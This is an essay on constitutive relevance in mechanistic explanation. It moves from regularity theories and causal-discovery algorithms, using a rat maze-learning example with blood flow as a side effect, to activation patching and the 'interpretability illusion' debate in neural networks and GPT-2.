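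Casini and Baumgartner simulated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 observations each from a slightly larger version of the amplifier. Under Gebharter's assumption about phenomena, an average of 16.4 per cent of the links PC drew were false. When they added random noise to the total gain, so that the transistors no longer fixed it exactly, the figure fell to 1.5 per cent. Without the noise, PC correctly found an arrow from the first transistor to the total gain in 51 per cent of the runs, and one from the second in only 26 per cent.

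Glymour, Ramsey and Wang defend the algorithm in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*. They argue that composition is usually not deterministic in the damaging sense, and that PC has already discovered what things are made of. In one test, it looked for carbonate minerals using the light that rocks reflect, and agreed with experts on whether they were present in 15 of 20 samples from the Mojave Desert. But a list of what a rock contains doesn't separate relevant parts from inert ones, just as an inventory of the eyeball would include its waste products. Their other example does separate them. Researchers used PC to search more than 20,000 plant genes for those that regulate flowering time, then tested its suggestions by disabling genes. However, flowering time is not a sum of gene activities in the way that the total gain is a sum of the transistors' gains.

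Glymour and colleagues concede the criticism about the amplifier. They say that one can always defeat PC by adding a variable that is a function of the others. Their advice is "So don't do that," but in this case the added variable is the phenomenon.

Casini and Baumgartner in effect follow the advice. They run PC once on the data without the parts, to check that the input affects the total gain and the gain affects the distortion. They also run it once on the data without the total gain. A part is a constituent if it lies on a causal path from the phenomenon's characteristic causes to its characteristic effects. In their simulations, at most 1.4 per cent of the links were false on average. PC found the path through the first transistor in 61.5 per cent of the runs and the path through the second in 42.5 per cent.

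For the car, one might choose pressing the accelerator as the characteristic cause and arriving somewhere as the effect. The engine and the wheels lie on a path between them, but the air conditioning does not. However, cruising also empties the fuel tank. If that counts as a characteristic effect, the air conditioning lies on a path to it, since the engine burns more fuel when it drives the compressor. The condition would then count the air conditioning as a constituent. Even a better choice of effects would not rule the air conditioning out, because Casini and Baumgartner offer only a sufficient condition, and a part that lies on no such path may still be a constituent.

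## Blood flow in the hippocampus of a rat learning a maze

Everybody knows that a car's engine moves it and its air conditioning does not, but neuroscientists usually don't know in advance which activities belong to a mechanism. Some of their evidence also comes from side effects. Functional MRI, for example, records changes in the brain's blood supply, not the activity of nerve cells.

Harbecke's standard example is a rat learning to navigate a water maze, a pool with a platform hidden under the surface. Researchers had long known that damage to the hippocampus impairs learning in rats. In 1973, Bliss and Lømo described long-term potentiation in rabbits. This strengthening of connections after activity is what one would expect of a memory mechanism, so potentiation soon became a candidate. Harris and colleagues showed the role of NMDA receptors in potentiation in 1984. Morris and collaborators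 then blocked these receptors in rats in the water maze, which impaired their spatial learning much as hippocampal damage does.

Harbecke's formula for this explanation has four named factors:

- I: the rat develops spatial memory.
- H: the hippocampus generates a spatial map.
- G: connections between certain hippocampal cells undergo long-term potentiation.
- F: NMDA receptors at these connections are active.

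(F ∧ X₁ ∨ Y₁ ⇒c G) ∧ (G ∧ X₂ ∨ Y₂ ⇒c H) ∧ (H ∧ X₃ ∨ Y₃ ⇒c I)

The sign ⇒c means that the left side meets Harbecke's clauses on sufficiency, necessity and parthood. As before, each X stands for further unnamed factors and each Y for alternatives. So active receptors partly constitute potentiation, which partly constitutes the map, which partly constitutes the memory.

### A by-product in the same tissue

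Active nerve cells also increase the blood flow around them. *Nitric Oxide Inactivation Mechanisms in the Brain* reports that stimulation raised both blood flow and nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels, in the living hippocampus. The two changes matched in time, place and size, but in some other experiments blocking nitric oxide did not change blood flow. NMDA receptors seem to contribute too. According to *Astrocytes amplify neurovascular coupling to sustained activation of neocortex in awake mice*, a drug that blocks these receptors strongly reduced the later part of the rise in blood flow, though it also reduced neural activity.

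In a passage that Baumgartner and Casini quote, Craver argues that changes in blood flow are not part of the mechanism for a cognitive task, because preventing them would not stop anyone from performing the task. Neither Craver nor Harbecke adds blood flow to the formula for the rat, as the test below does.

Let B mean that blood flow rises in the region where the receptors are. To keep the table small, suppose that only active receptors normally make it rise, and that potentiation has no alternative mechanism.

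| Row | F: receptors active | X₁: other conditions met | B: blood flow rises | G: potentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? |

F and B have the same values in the first four rows, so B ∧ X₁ ↔ G is as good a minimal theory as F ∧ X₁ ↔ G. The parthood clause doesn't rule out B, because blood vessels run throughout the region.

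Row 5 describes a rat whose receptors are active while something keeps the blood flow from rising. If potentiation still occurs, F ∧ X₁ ↔ G is the only minimal theory, and blood flow is not a constituent. If potentiation fails, F ∧ X₁ is no longer sufficient, and the only minimal theory is B ∧ X₁ ↔ G, which leaves out the receptors. To show that both factors are indispensable, researchers would also have to raise the blood flow while the receptors are blocked and find no potentiation.

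### Reducing the blood flow

Researchers have come close to producing row 5 in another part of the brain. *Microglia modulate blood flow, neurovascular coupling, and hypoperfusion via purinergic actions* describes an experiment on mice without microglia, the brain's immune cells. Stimulating a mouse's whiskers increases the volume of blood in the area of cortex that receives signals from them. Ultrasound imaging showed that this increase was 28 per cent smaller in the mice without microglia than in control mice.

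The researchers repeated the experiment while recording neural activity with electrodes. They isolated the signals of 42 cells in control mice, 41 in mice without microglia and 61 in mice lacking a receptor through which microglia affect blood flow. Changes in the neural responses did not explain the weaker response of the blood vessels.

The experiment gives a 1 for neural activity and a 0 for blood flow if B means a rise of normal size. If B means any rise at all, the experiment adds no new configuration, because most of the rise remained. The experiment also leaves the last column blank, since the researchers measured responses to whisker stimulation, not potentiation or learning.

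Stronger suppression is possible, but nobody seems to have a drug that removes the whole response. *What is the key mediator of the neurovascular coupling response?* (Hosford and Gourine, 2019) compares 79 attempts to inhibit it in living animals. The most effective single target was the enzyme that makes nitric oxide in nerve cells, and blocking it reduced the response by 64 per cent. *Close temporal coupling of neuronal activity and tissue oxygen responses* cites earlier findings that the drug 7-NI reduces the response by 50 to 70 per cent without weakening the electrical signal from the cells. But nitric oxide also carries signals between nerve cells, so if a rat on such a drug failed to learn, the weaker blood flow response might not be the reason.

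*3D optogenetic control of arteriole diameter in vivo* presents a more direct method. It uses mice with a light-sensitive protein in their blood vessel walls, so researchers can constrict a vessel with a pulse of light and offset the widening that a visual stimulus would cause. The article proposes recording neural activity at the same time to find out how much nerve cells depend on the extra blood. Nerve cells need energy to restore their resting voltage and recycle their chemical messengers, and a shortage could affect some types more than others.

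Whether blood flow matters to maze learning may therefore depend on the time scale. A nerve cell might function without the extra blood for a few seconds but not for an entire training session. Some evidence suggests that blood flow matters over weeks. In *Treatment with the mitochondrial‐targeted antioxidant peptide SS‐31 rescues neurovascular coupling responses*, 24-month-old mice received an antioxidant for two weeks. Their blood flow responded better to whisker stimulation, and their spatial working memory improved. But the drug acts on mitochondria, which nerve cells also have, so the better memory may not have come from the better blood flow.

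The verdict also depends on which levels of blood flow are compared. The extra blood during learning may make no difference compared with the resting supply, but removing the blood supply altogether certainly would. Craver treats such necessities as background conditions. For example, the heart has to beat while somebody completes a word from its first letters, but it is not part of the mechanism for completing words.

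Harbecke's definition has no separate category for background conditions inside the system, so it treats the resting blood supply like the car's axle. The supply counts as a constituent of potentiation if the table includes rats that have had a stroke, but not if it includes only rats whose supply never fails.

### The difference test

Harbecke's method for finding constituents adapts John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations that are alike except for one factor. Harbecke's method assumes that a complete mechanism guarantees the phenomenon and that the phenomenon never occurs without one. It also assumes homogeneity, meaning that the situations do not differ in any other relevant way. Researchers first hypothesize that a minimally sufficient condition exists, without knowing its members. If the phenomenon occurs with the factor and not without it, they add the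 factor to the condition.

Harbecke illustrates this with a 2007 brain-imaging study by Domes and colleagues. One group of people received the hormone oxytocin through the nose 45 minutes before a scan, and the other received a placebo. In Harbecke's simplified table, the relevant activation of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, occurs only in the oxytocin group, so oxytocin is partly constitutive of it. (According to its title, the study found that oxytocin *attenuates* the amygdala's responses, so the table is better read as an illustration of the method than as a summary of the result.)

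The researchers detected the activation with functional MRI. Harbecke calls a signal like this an instrumental variable, a measurable effect that stands in for something one cannot observe directly. The MRI signal depends on the blood supply, so the same set-up could not test whether a rise in blood flow is a constituent. Preventing the rise would make the activation seem to disappear, even if the nerve cells carried on as before. The water maze avoids this problem because researchers can judge from the rat's swimming what it has learned.

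### Combinations that researchers cannot produce

Testing two factors together requires four situations: both present, each present without the other, and both absent. Harbecke (2018), in *Constitutive inference and the problem of a complete variation of factors*, acknowledges that researchers often cannot produce all the combinations, because the constituents of a mechanism act on one another.

The NMDA receptors show why. At rest, magnesium ions block their channels. Strong stimulation drives the magnesium out, and calcium flows into the cell and activates enzymes called kinases. These make the connection more sensitive, for example by adding receptors. To test receptors and kinases together, researchers would need active kinases in a cell with blocked receptors, which does not normally happen. They could activate the kinases by another route, but that would introduce a further difference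 between the situations and violate homogeneity. The connection might also strengthen as usual, making the receptors seem irrelevant although they are constituents.

Harbecke's answer is the rule from the car example, that researchers test factors together only if none causes another. Harbecke calls this requirement "independent instantiability", and a mechanism's slices meet it. Researchers first form the largest sets of factors that meet it, then run the difference test on each set. In Harbecke's abstract example, a mechanism with seven constituents has five such sets of two to four members each, and the tests together identify all seven.

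Researchers cannot test receptors and blood flow together, because the receptors affect blood flow. They can test kinases and blood flow together if neither affects the other. If potentiation occurs whenever the kinases are active, with or without a rise in blood flow, the method excludes blood flow. But if a shortage of blood slows the kinases, researchers cannot test the two together. They therefore need to know something about how blood flow affects the cell before they can design a test of whether it matters.

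### Whether the test can mislead

Baumgartner and Casini object to Craver's theory on the grounds that interventions on mechanisms are fat-handed. Harbecke also considers a version of this objection aimed at the difference test. Suppose researchers use a drug to suppress the rise in blood flow, and the rat fails to learn. The drug may have affected learning through the blood flow or along a separate path. If the test cannot distinguish these cases, it may count blood flow as a constituent when it isn't one.

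Harbecke's reply is the same as in the car example, where stopping the engine also stopped the air conditioning. If blood flow is not a constituent, the drug must have changed an actual constituent, such as receptor activity, so homogeneity failed and no conclusion follows from the test.

This reply shows that the method gives no false results when its assumptions hold, but not how to find out whether they hold. Harbecke concedes that an experimenter can never control every possible difference. It is also unclear what homogeneity allows. Blocking the receptors changes the calcium level and the kinases too. If such knock-on changes violated homogeneity, the test could not identify the receptors as constituents. But if researchers may disregard the knock-on effects of the factor they are testing, they may also disregard the effects on nerve cells starved by a constricted vessel. Blood flow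 then passes the test whenever the constriction lasts long enough to impair learning.

Casini also objected at a conference in 2017 that the test is redundant once researchers know how all the parts are causally connected. Harbecke agrees that complete causal knowledge would make the test uninformative. If varying each part changes the behaviour that indicates the phenomenon, and the parts are located where the phenomenon is, researchers can infer that they are all constituents. But Harbecke replies that researchers almost never have such knowledge. Harbecke also does not think they can simply look for the causes of the rat's swimming, because the activity of a receptor may be too fine-grained to count as a cause of something as large as a swim.

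### Blood flow in the mLCA program

Mierau and colleagues do not report running their program, mLCA ("multi-level coincidence analysis"), on a table with a side effect, but their description is enough to work out roughly what would happen. Suppose the user assigns receptors, blood flow and X₁ to the lower level and potentiation to the level above. The program treats a formula as a possible constitution relation if all the factors on its left side are on one level and the factor on its right side is on the next level up.

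If the table includes row 5 and potentiation occurs there, only F ∧ X₁ ↔ G qualifies, so blood flow is not a constituent. If the table also has a column for whatever suppressed the blood flow, mLCA can represent the rise in blood flow as a lower-level effect of the receptors.

Without row 5, receptors and blood flow are coextensive. The program groups such factors together and tries every way of connecting them that avoids a causal circle, so it considers models with causation in either direction between the two. The user can rule out blood flow affecting the receptors by entering a causal order. But B ∧ X₁ ↔ G still qualifies as a possible constitution relation, and the program allows several combinations on one level to constitute the same phenomenon. The program therefore has no basis for excluding blood flow, which would look like a later stage of the mechanism.

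This isn't a fault in the search. In 9,539 randomly generated tables with a single level, mLCA found the same models as CNA, once Mierau and colleagues had filtered CNA's results to meet the same conditions. By default, CNA and the related program QCA delete coextensive factors from the analysis. Mierau and colleagues want to keep them, because two groups of neurons that are always active together may both matter to an explanation. But a program that keeps such neurons based only on the table must also keep a side effect that is always present with them.

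Mierau and colleagues suggest that researchers could reduce the number of models by adding what they know about anatomy, such as which brain network projects to which. They acknowledge that the program would then need some of the causal information it is supposed to find.

### Between the input and the output

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, start from causal relations instead. They describe a phenomenon as a process leading from an input to an output, and hold that constituents lie causally between the two. The input must help produce the constituent's activity, and that activity must help produce the output.

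In the rat example, the input is a training session in the pool and the output is a direct swim to the platform the next day. Training activates the receptors, and their activity helps to produce the later swim. Training also increases blood flow, but if the extra blood makes no difference to the cells during a session, no causal path leads from it to the swim. In that case the increased blood flow is not a constituent, even if it accompanies active receptors in every rat that has ever lived. Row 5 is not needed as long as we know the causal paths from another source.

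To establish that a part lies between input and output, Craver and colleagues combine three experiments:

- Researchers start the process while inhibiting the part, and the output changes or fails to occur.
- They stimulate the part, and the output occurs.
- They start the process and detect both the part's activity and the output.

The activity must also be of the same kind in all the experiments, and its values must overlap across them. Craver and colleagues illustrate this matching condition with a worm. Stroking the worm's head makes a certain nerve cell fire faster, and extreme stimulation of that cell can kill it, but stroking the head cannot.

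Cutting off the blood supply to the hippocampus would keep a rat from learning, but it would fail the matching condition because it would reduce the flow far below any level that occurs during normal training. It therefore wouldn't show that the rise in blood flow is a constituent. Preventing only the rise would be a fair test, and so would increasing the flow by itself. Stimulating astrocytes, a type of supporting cell, did something similar in the study of awake mice. The late rise in blood flow grew, while the overall calcium response of the nerve cells did not change.

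Baumgartner and Casini object that these experiments can identify constituents but never exclude a part, so failing them would not show that blood flow is not a constituent. This is a fair criticism of the test, but not of the idea behind it. If being a constituent means lying causally between input and output, a part that does not lie there is not a constituent. Researchers who know that no causal path leads from the blood flow to the swim may therefore exclude it.

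Another objection is that the proposal turns constitution into a form of causation. Tapping a worm's head changes the input to its movement, but changing the relation between input and output would require rewiring its brain. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the experiments investigate ordinary causal links between separate events and have little to do with how a whole depends on its parts. This may matter little to someone who only wants to know whether blood flow belongs to the mechanism, but it matters more for Craver's earlier claim that constitutive explanation is a distinct, non-causal kind.

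The most damaging objection is that "causally between" is ambiguous. If it means lying on a path of causal links from input to output, two of the three experiments are enough to establish it, and the matching condition is unnecessary. If it means that some influence travels from the input through the part to the output, all three experiments and the matching condition together are not enough. Baumgartner and Casini construct a case in which the input affects a part only under some background conditions and the part affects the output only under others. Each experiment succeeds in a suitable background, but no influence travels the whole path.

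Something similar could happen with blood flow. Suppose training raises blood flow in young rats, whose memory does not depend on the rise, and no longer affects it in old rats, whose memory does depend on its level. Researchers who detected the rise in young rats and did the other experiments on old ones would wrongly conclude that blood flow is a constituent in both. They can avoid this by keeping the background the same throughout and blocking every other path, which is the kind of test Baumgartner and Casini recommend.

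A third reading would also count anything that merely makes the process possible as a constituent. This would include the bicycle's bottom bracket, which pedalling does not change, but also gravity, as Baumgartner and Casini point out. One could admit only conditions inside the system, but Craver and colleagues no longer define a phenomenon as the behaviour of a particular system. Even with that restriction, the resting blood supply would be a constituent of the rat's learning, since it is inside the hippocampus and makes learning possible, and only the extra blood would be excluded from the mechanism.

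Craver and colleagues developed their account for particular processes, and they suggest that Mackie's INUS conditions might help extend it to types. One could add to Harbecke's definition that a constituent must lie on a causal path from input to output. This would exclude the rise in blood flow even without row 5, as long as the rise has no effect on learning. But the same table could not be used to identify the causal paths, because it fits a chain from receptors through blood flow to potentiation just as well as it fits blood flow being a side effect. Craver and colleagues rely instead on the idea that causes produce their effects through continuous processes, and they leave open what production is.

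## A three-unit network with an unused copy of its input

It seems impossible to stop the rise in blood flow in a rat's hippocampus without changing anything else. In an artificial neural network, researchers can set any part to any value and leave the rest alone. They can therefore produce any rows missing from a table, but they then have to decide which rows count.

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activations of earlier units by numbers called weights and adds up the results. To find out what a unit does, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its activation with zero or another constant. They can also patch it, which means running the network on one input but giving the unit the activation it had on another. If the output then changes to what it would have been for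 the other input, the unit seems to carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, use a network with three units between its input x and its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches it only through h₃. The unit h₁ holds a copy of the input, but its weight is 0, so the copy has no effect. (*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that trained networks can also hold information they don't use.) The unit h₂ could affect the output strongly, but it receives nothing from the input and stays at 0. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ "causally disconnected" and h₂ "dormant". They do not discuss constitution, so the truth tables below go beyond their paper.

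### Two units that always agree

Suppose the input is always 0 or 1, and let the phenomenon P be a run of the network that ends with a positive output. The units' activities are parts of the run, so they all satisfy the parthood clause. H₁, H₂ and H₃ each mean that the corresponding unit has a positive activation.

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

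H₁ and H₃ are coextensive, so H₁ ↔ P and H₃ ↔ P are both minimal theories. Under Harbecke's definition and Couch's, the unused copy is therefore a constituent along with the working unit, but h₂ is not, because it is never active.

This case resembles the car whose air conditioning has no switch, except that neither h₁ nor h₃ acts on the other. We therefore cannot distinguish them by which one drives the other. Testing more inputs does not distinguish them either, since both always equal x. Defining constituents by shared causes gives the same result if the input is the only cause under study, because any change in the input changes both units.

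### Setting the units independently

Researchers can separate the two units by overriding them. If each unit can be 0 or 1 regardless of the input, there are eight configurations.

| h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The outputs in the upper half of the table are the same as those in the lower half, so h₁ makes no difference and is left out of the minimal theory. But the only minimal theory of a positive output is now H₂ ∨ H₃ ↔ P, which includes H₂ to cover the rows where h₂ is 1 and h₃ is 0. The definition therefore counts h₂ as a constituent, although h₂ has never done anything in an ordinary run. Defining the phenomenon as an output of exactly 1 does not remove h₂, because the minimal theory then requires h₃ to be active and h₂ to be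 silent, which makes the silence of h₂ a constituent.

One can exclude h₂ by allowing each unit only the values it takes on ordinary inputs, which are 0 and 1 for h₁ and h₃ but only 0 for h₂. In the four remaining rows, the output is positive exactly when h₃ is 1. The only minimal theory is then H₃ ↔ P, which is correct.

This limit applies to the value of each unit, not to combinations of values. In two of the four rows h₁ and h₃ differ, which never happens in an ordinary run. If the combinations had to be natural too, only the original two rows would remain and h₁ would be included again. In ordinary runs, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ always equals h₃. The repair keeps h₂ at 0 but lets h₁ and h₃ differ, and the ordinary runs give no reason to break the second regularity rather than the first.

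The repair also excludes working parts that never vary. If the network multiplied h₃ by a fourth unit whose activation was always 1, it could not copy its input without that unit, but the unit would count as redundant, like an axle that never breaks. In larger networks, whether the repair excludes a unit also depends on which inputs count as ordinary, since a unit can be dormant on one task and active on another.

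Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single units will eventually produce unnatural combinations unless the natural states fill a box whose sides run parallel to the units' axes. They consider an unnatural state harmless for many purposes if it differs from a natural one only in ways that have no effect on later parts of the network. The state (1, 0, 0) meets this condition, because it differs from the natural state (0, 0, 0) only in h₁, which has no effect on the output. But one must already know that h₁ is idle to know that the condition is met.

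### A direction that combines the two idle units

Researchers often look for directions rather than single units because large networks seem to spread information over many units. In the three-unit network, a direction is a vector of length 1. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 weights h₁ and h₂ equally and h₃ not at all. The network's coordinate along v is c = (h₁ + h₂)/√2.

Patching along v replaces this coordinate with its value c′ from another run and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

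patched state = h + (c′ − c)v

Take a run with x = 0 and patch it from a run with x′ = 1:

- The original state is (0, 0, 0), so c = 0.
- The other run's state is (1, 0, 1), so c′ = 1/√2.
- The patched state is (0, 0, 0) + (½, ½, 0) = (½, ½, 0).
- The output is 0·½ + 2·½ + 1·0 = 1.

Now take a run with x = 1 and patch it from a run with x′ = 0:

- The original state is (1, 0, 1), so c = 1/√2.
- The other run's state is (0, 0, 0), so c′ = 0.
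- The patched state is (1, 0, 1) − (½, ½, 0) = (½, −½, 1).
- The output is 0·½ + 2·(−½) + 1·1 = 0.

The output equals x′ both times, although neither patch changes h₃. The coordinate c varies with the input because of h₁, and the patch changes the output because of h₂. In an ordinary run, neither h₁ nor h₂ affects the output.

The direction v passes a regularity test, because in ordinary runs c is positive exactly when the output is. It also passes a manipulation test, because changing the input changes c, and changing c changes the output. Ablating v in a run with x = 1 makes the output 0, just as ablating h₃ does. The matching condition that Craver and colleagues added in 2021 does not exclude v either, because the patches give c only values it also has in ordinary runs.

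Adding the patched runs to the table makes matters worse for the regularity definition.

| Run | h₃ | c | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1/√2 | 1 |
| x = 0, patched along v from x′ = 1 | 0 | 1/√2 | 1 |
| x = 1, patched along v from x′ = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is positive exactly when c is, whatever the value of h₃. The only minimal theory therefore includes the direction c and leaves out h₃, the one unit that normally affects the output. Limiting h₃ and c to their natural ranges changes nothing, because neither leaves its range. The limit excludes the patched runs only if the table also has a column for h₂, which takes the unnatural values ½ and −½ in those runs.

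Researchers who also patch h₃ can tell that they must have missed something. If they set h₃ to 1 in a run with x = 0, the state is (0, 0, 1), c is 0 and the output is 1. In the last row of the table, h₃ and c have the same values but the output is 0. The values of h₃ and c therefore do not determine the output.

They can also block the path through h₃, as Baumgartner and Casini recommend. If they hold h₃ at 0 and change the input from 0 to 1, c rises to 1/√2 but h₂ and the output stay at 0, so the signal does not travel along v.

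### Whether the units are the right parts

All of this assumes that h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues show that one can describe the same network using three other directions at right angles to one another.

| Direction | Activation | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x/√2 | √2 |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −3x/√6 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | √3 |

In the new description, as in the old one, one direction copies the input and passes it on, another copies it but has no effect, and the third is dormant. But the working direction is now v, and h₃ is a mixture of the unused copy and the dormant direction. If we limit these three coordinates to their natural ranges, the regularity definition admits only v.

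Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between h₃ and v is artificial in such a small network. They argue that redrawing the parts this way in a language model would mix components that do different jobs, such as the attention heads that move information between words and the layers that process each word separately. This is a reason to respect the boundaries between components, but it does not show which directions inside a component are its parts.

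Larger examples have the same ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "either but not both". They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of each in several places in the network.

Some philosophers would not expect a single answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend judging a division into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The two descriptions of the three-unit network predict the result of every patch equally well, so prediction, at least, gives no reason to prefer either.

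### The same effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues designed the small network to explain something they had found in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a processing layer between these two groups of heads, seemed to contribute little.

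The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a direction by adjusting it until patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, then tested both on new names and sentence patterns. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

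| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Replacing everything in the MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name, yet patching one direction in it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared once the researchers took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. These weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so they ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions, and there is plenty of room for unused copies like h₁. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. (There, "ignored" means ignored by the three heads that pick the name.)

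Patching 100 directions in the MLP together gave a similar result. The effect was 62 per cent, but it fell to 17 per cent when the researchers patched the ignored and the effective parts as separate directions. They also gave a copy of the MLP random weights and added only the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. They still found a direction that had an even stronger effect than the original one. The random weights were not trained on names, so the patch's success can hardly show that the real layer has learned anything about them.

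The team found similar directions in a larger model, GPT2-XL. Patching along these directions could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that patching along such a direction is nearly equivalent to a known method of editing a fact by changing a layer's weights. This explains an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

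These results could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other out, so that patching one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think it unlikely. They expect such directions in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs carried the signal and cancelled it out.

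### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped to develop. They reject the word "illusion" because natural activations often vary in ways that later layers ignore, and they see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid those dimensions. They also point out that one can read the three-unit network as computing x − x + x, where v contributes the first x, the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 cancels it, and h₃ contributes the last.

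Their main objection is that the test for illusions classifies h₃ itself as an illusion. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector has only 20 per cent of the effect of patching h₃. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, for example, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

The figure depends on leaving the arrow at its shortened length. Wu and colleagues write that stretching it back to length 1 would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network stretching removes the illusion. The stretched arrow is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives an output of exactly x′. However, v gives the same stretched arrow, so it passes the test as well. Without stretching, v keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Neither version of the test favours the working unit over the idle mixture, so the objection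 stands, although its calculation needs correcting.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The percentages in the table can exaggerate small changes. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that we should not expect a single component to change the answer alone, since four heads write the signal and three read it.

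The two groups hardly differ on the location of the signal. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of cases, whereas a direction in the MLP did so in only 4 per cent. Their stronger complaint is that the Eiffel Tower experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may work only for those two facts. But the result with random weights comes from the names task and does not depend on this design.

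### Ways to detect or avoid the effect

A simple check is to compare a direction with the whole state it belongs to. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this because copying a whole state involves no training, so training cannot have created its effect. The check flags the direction in GPT-2's MLP, since 46.7 per cent is far above −8 per cent. But it does not flag v, because replacing all three units also gives an output of x′.

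However, a method that optimises for larger effects would not select v. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, the most effective direction in the three-unit network changes the output by about 2.08 times the change in the input, which the check would detect. In six small language models, learned directions had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, learned directions changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of changing the whole input.

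Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such an effect as evidence that the network uses that place. They also stress that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also has a larger effect than its whole state, 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent.

Other checks test for unnatural states. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched state that lies far from the normal range, and labels the patch "pernicious" if it also changes the result by at least a tenth of the original difference. This rule is too strict for the three-unit network because it would reject the experiment that identifies h₃. Patching h₃ to 0 in a run with x = 1 produces (1, 0, 0), which is not a natural state, and changes the output completely.

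Grant and colleagues instead correct the patched state in one example. Their network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and one of its units stays silent for all natural inputs. They add the average difference between the classes to two class-B states, and the network then puts both in class A. In one case, it does so only because the silent unit switches on. When they move the patched state to the nearest point between natural class-A states, the network no longer puts it in class A. They conclude that the patch worked only because it moved the state outside the natural range.

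The correction proves less than it seems to, because the corrected point lies halfway between two class-A states, and the network does not put this midpoint in class A with or without the patch. The same correction would also undo the paper's other case, in which the patch worked through a unit that natural class-A inputs do activate.

Researchers can also choose directions that keep patched states natural. Grant and colleagues train directions with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average natural state with the intended values. On artificial data, this reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. They caution that a hidden path may still be active despite the smaller distance. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for groups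 of directions that carry little information about one another, so that researchers can recombine them without creating unnatural states.

In the three-unit network, both approaches favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Patching along it replaces the natural state (0, 0, 0) with the natural state (1, 0, 1), and the state doesn't vary with the input in any orthogonal direction. This avoids v but doesn't distinguish the working unit from its unused copy. Because h₁ and h₃ are equal in every natural state, only an unnatural state can separate them, and unnatural states can also activate a dormant unit.

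### Patched runs as evidence for a regularity theory

A regularity theorist can accept patched runs as further configurations without adopting a manipulation theory. On a manipulation theory, h₃ is relevant because the output would change if somebody intervened on h₃. A regularity theory needs only the row in which h₁ is 1 and h₃ is 0, however it came about, so a faulty chip that held h₃ at 0 would do as well as a deliberate patch. Harbecke's difference test already uses experiments in this way, and keeping everything else the same is much easier in software than in a rat.

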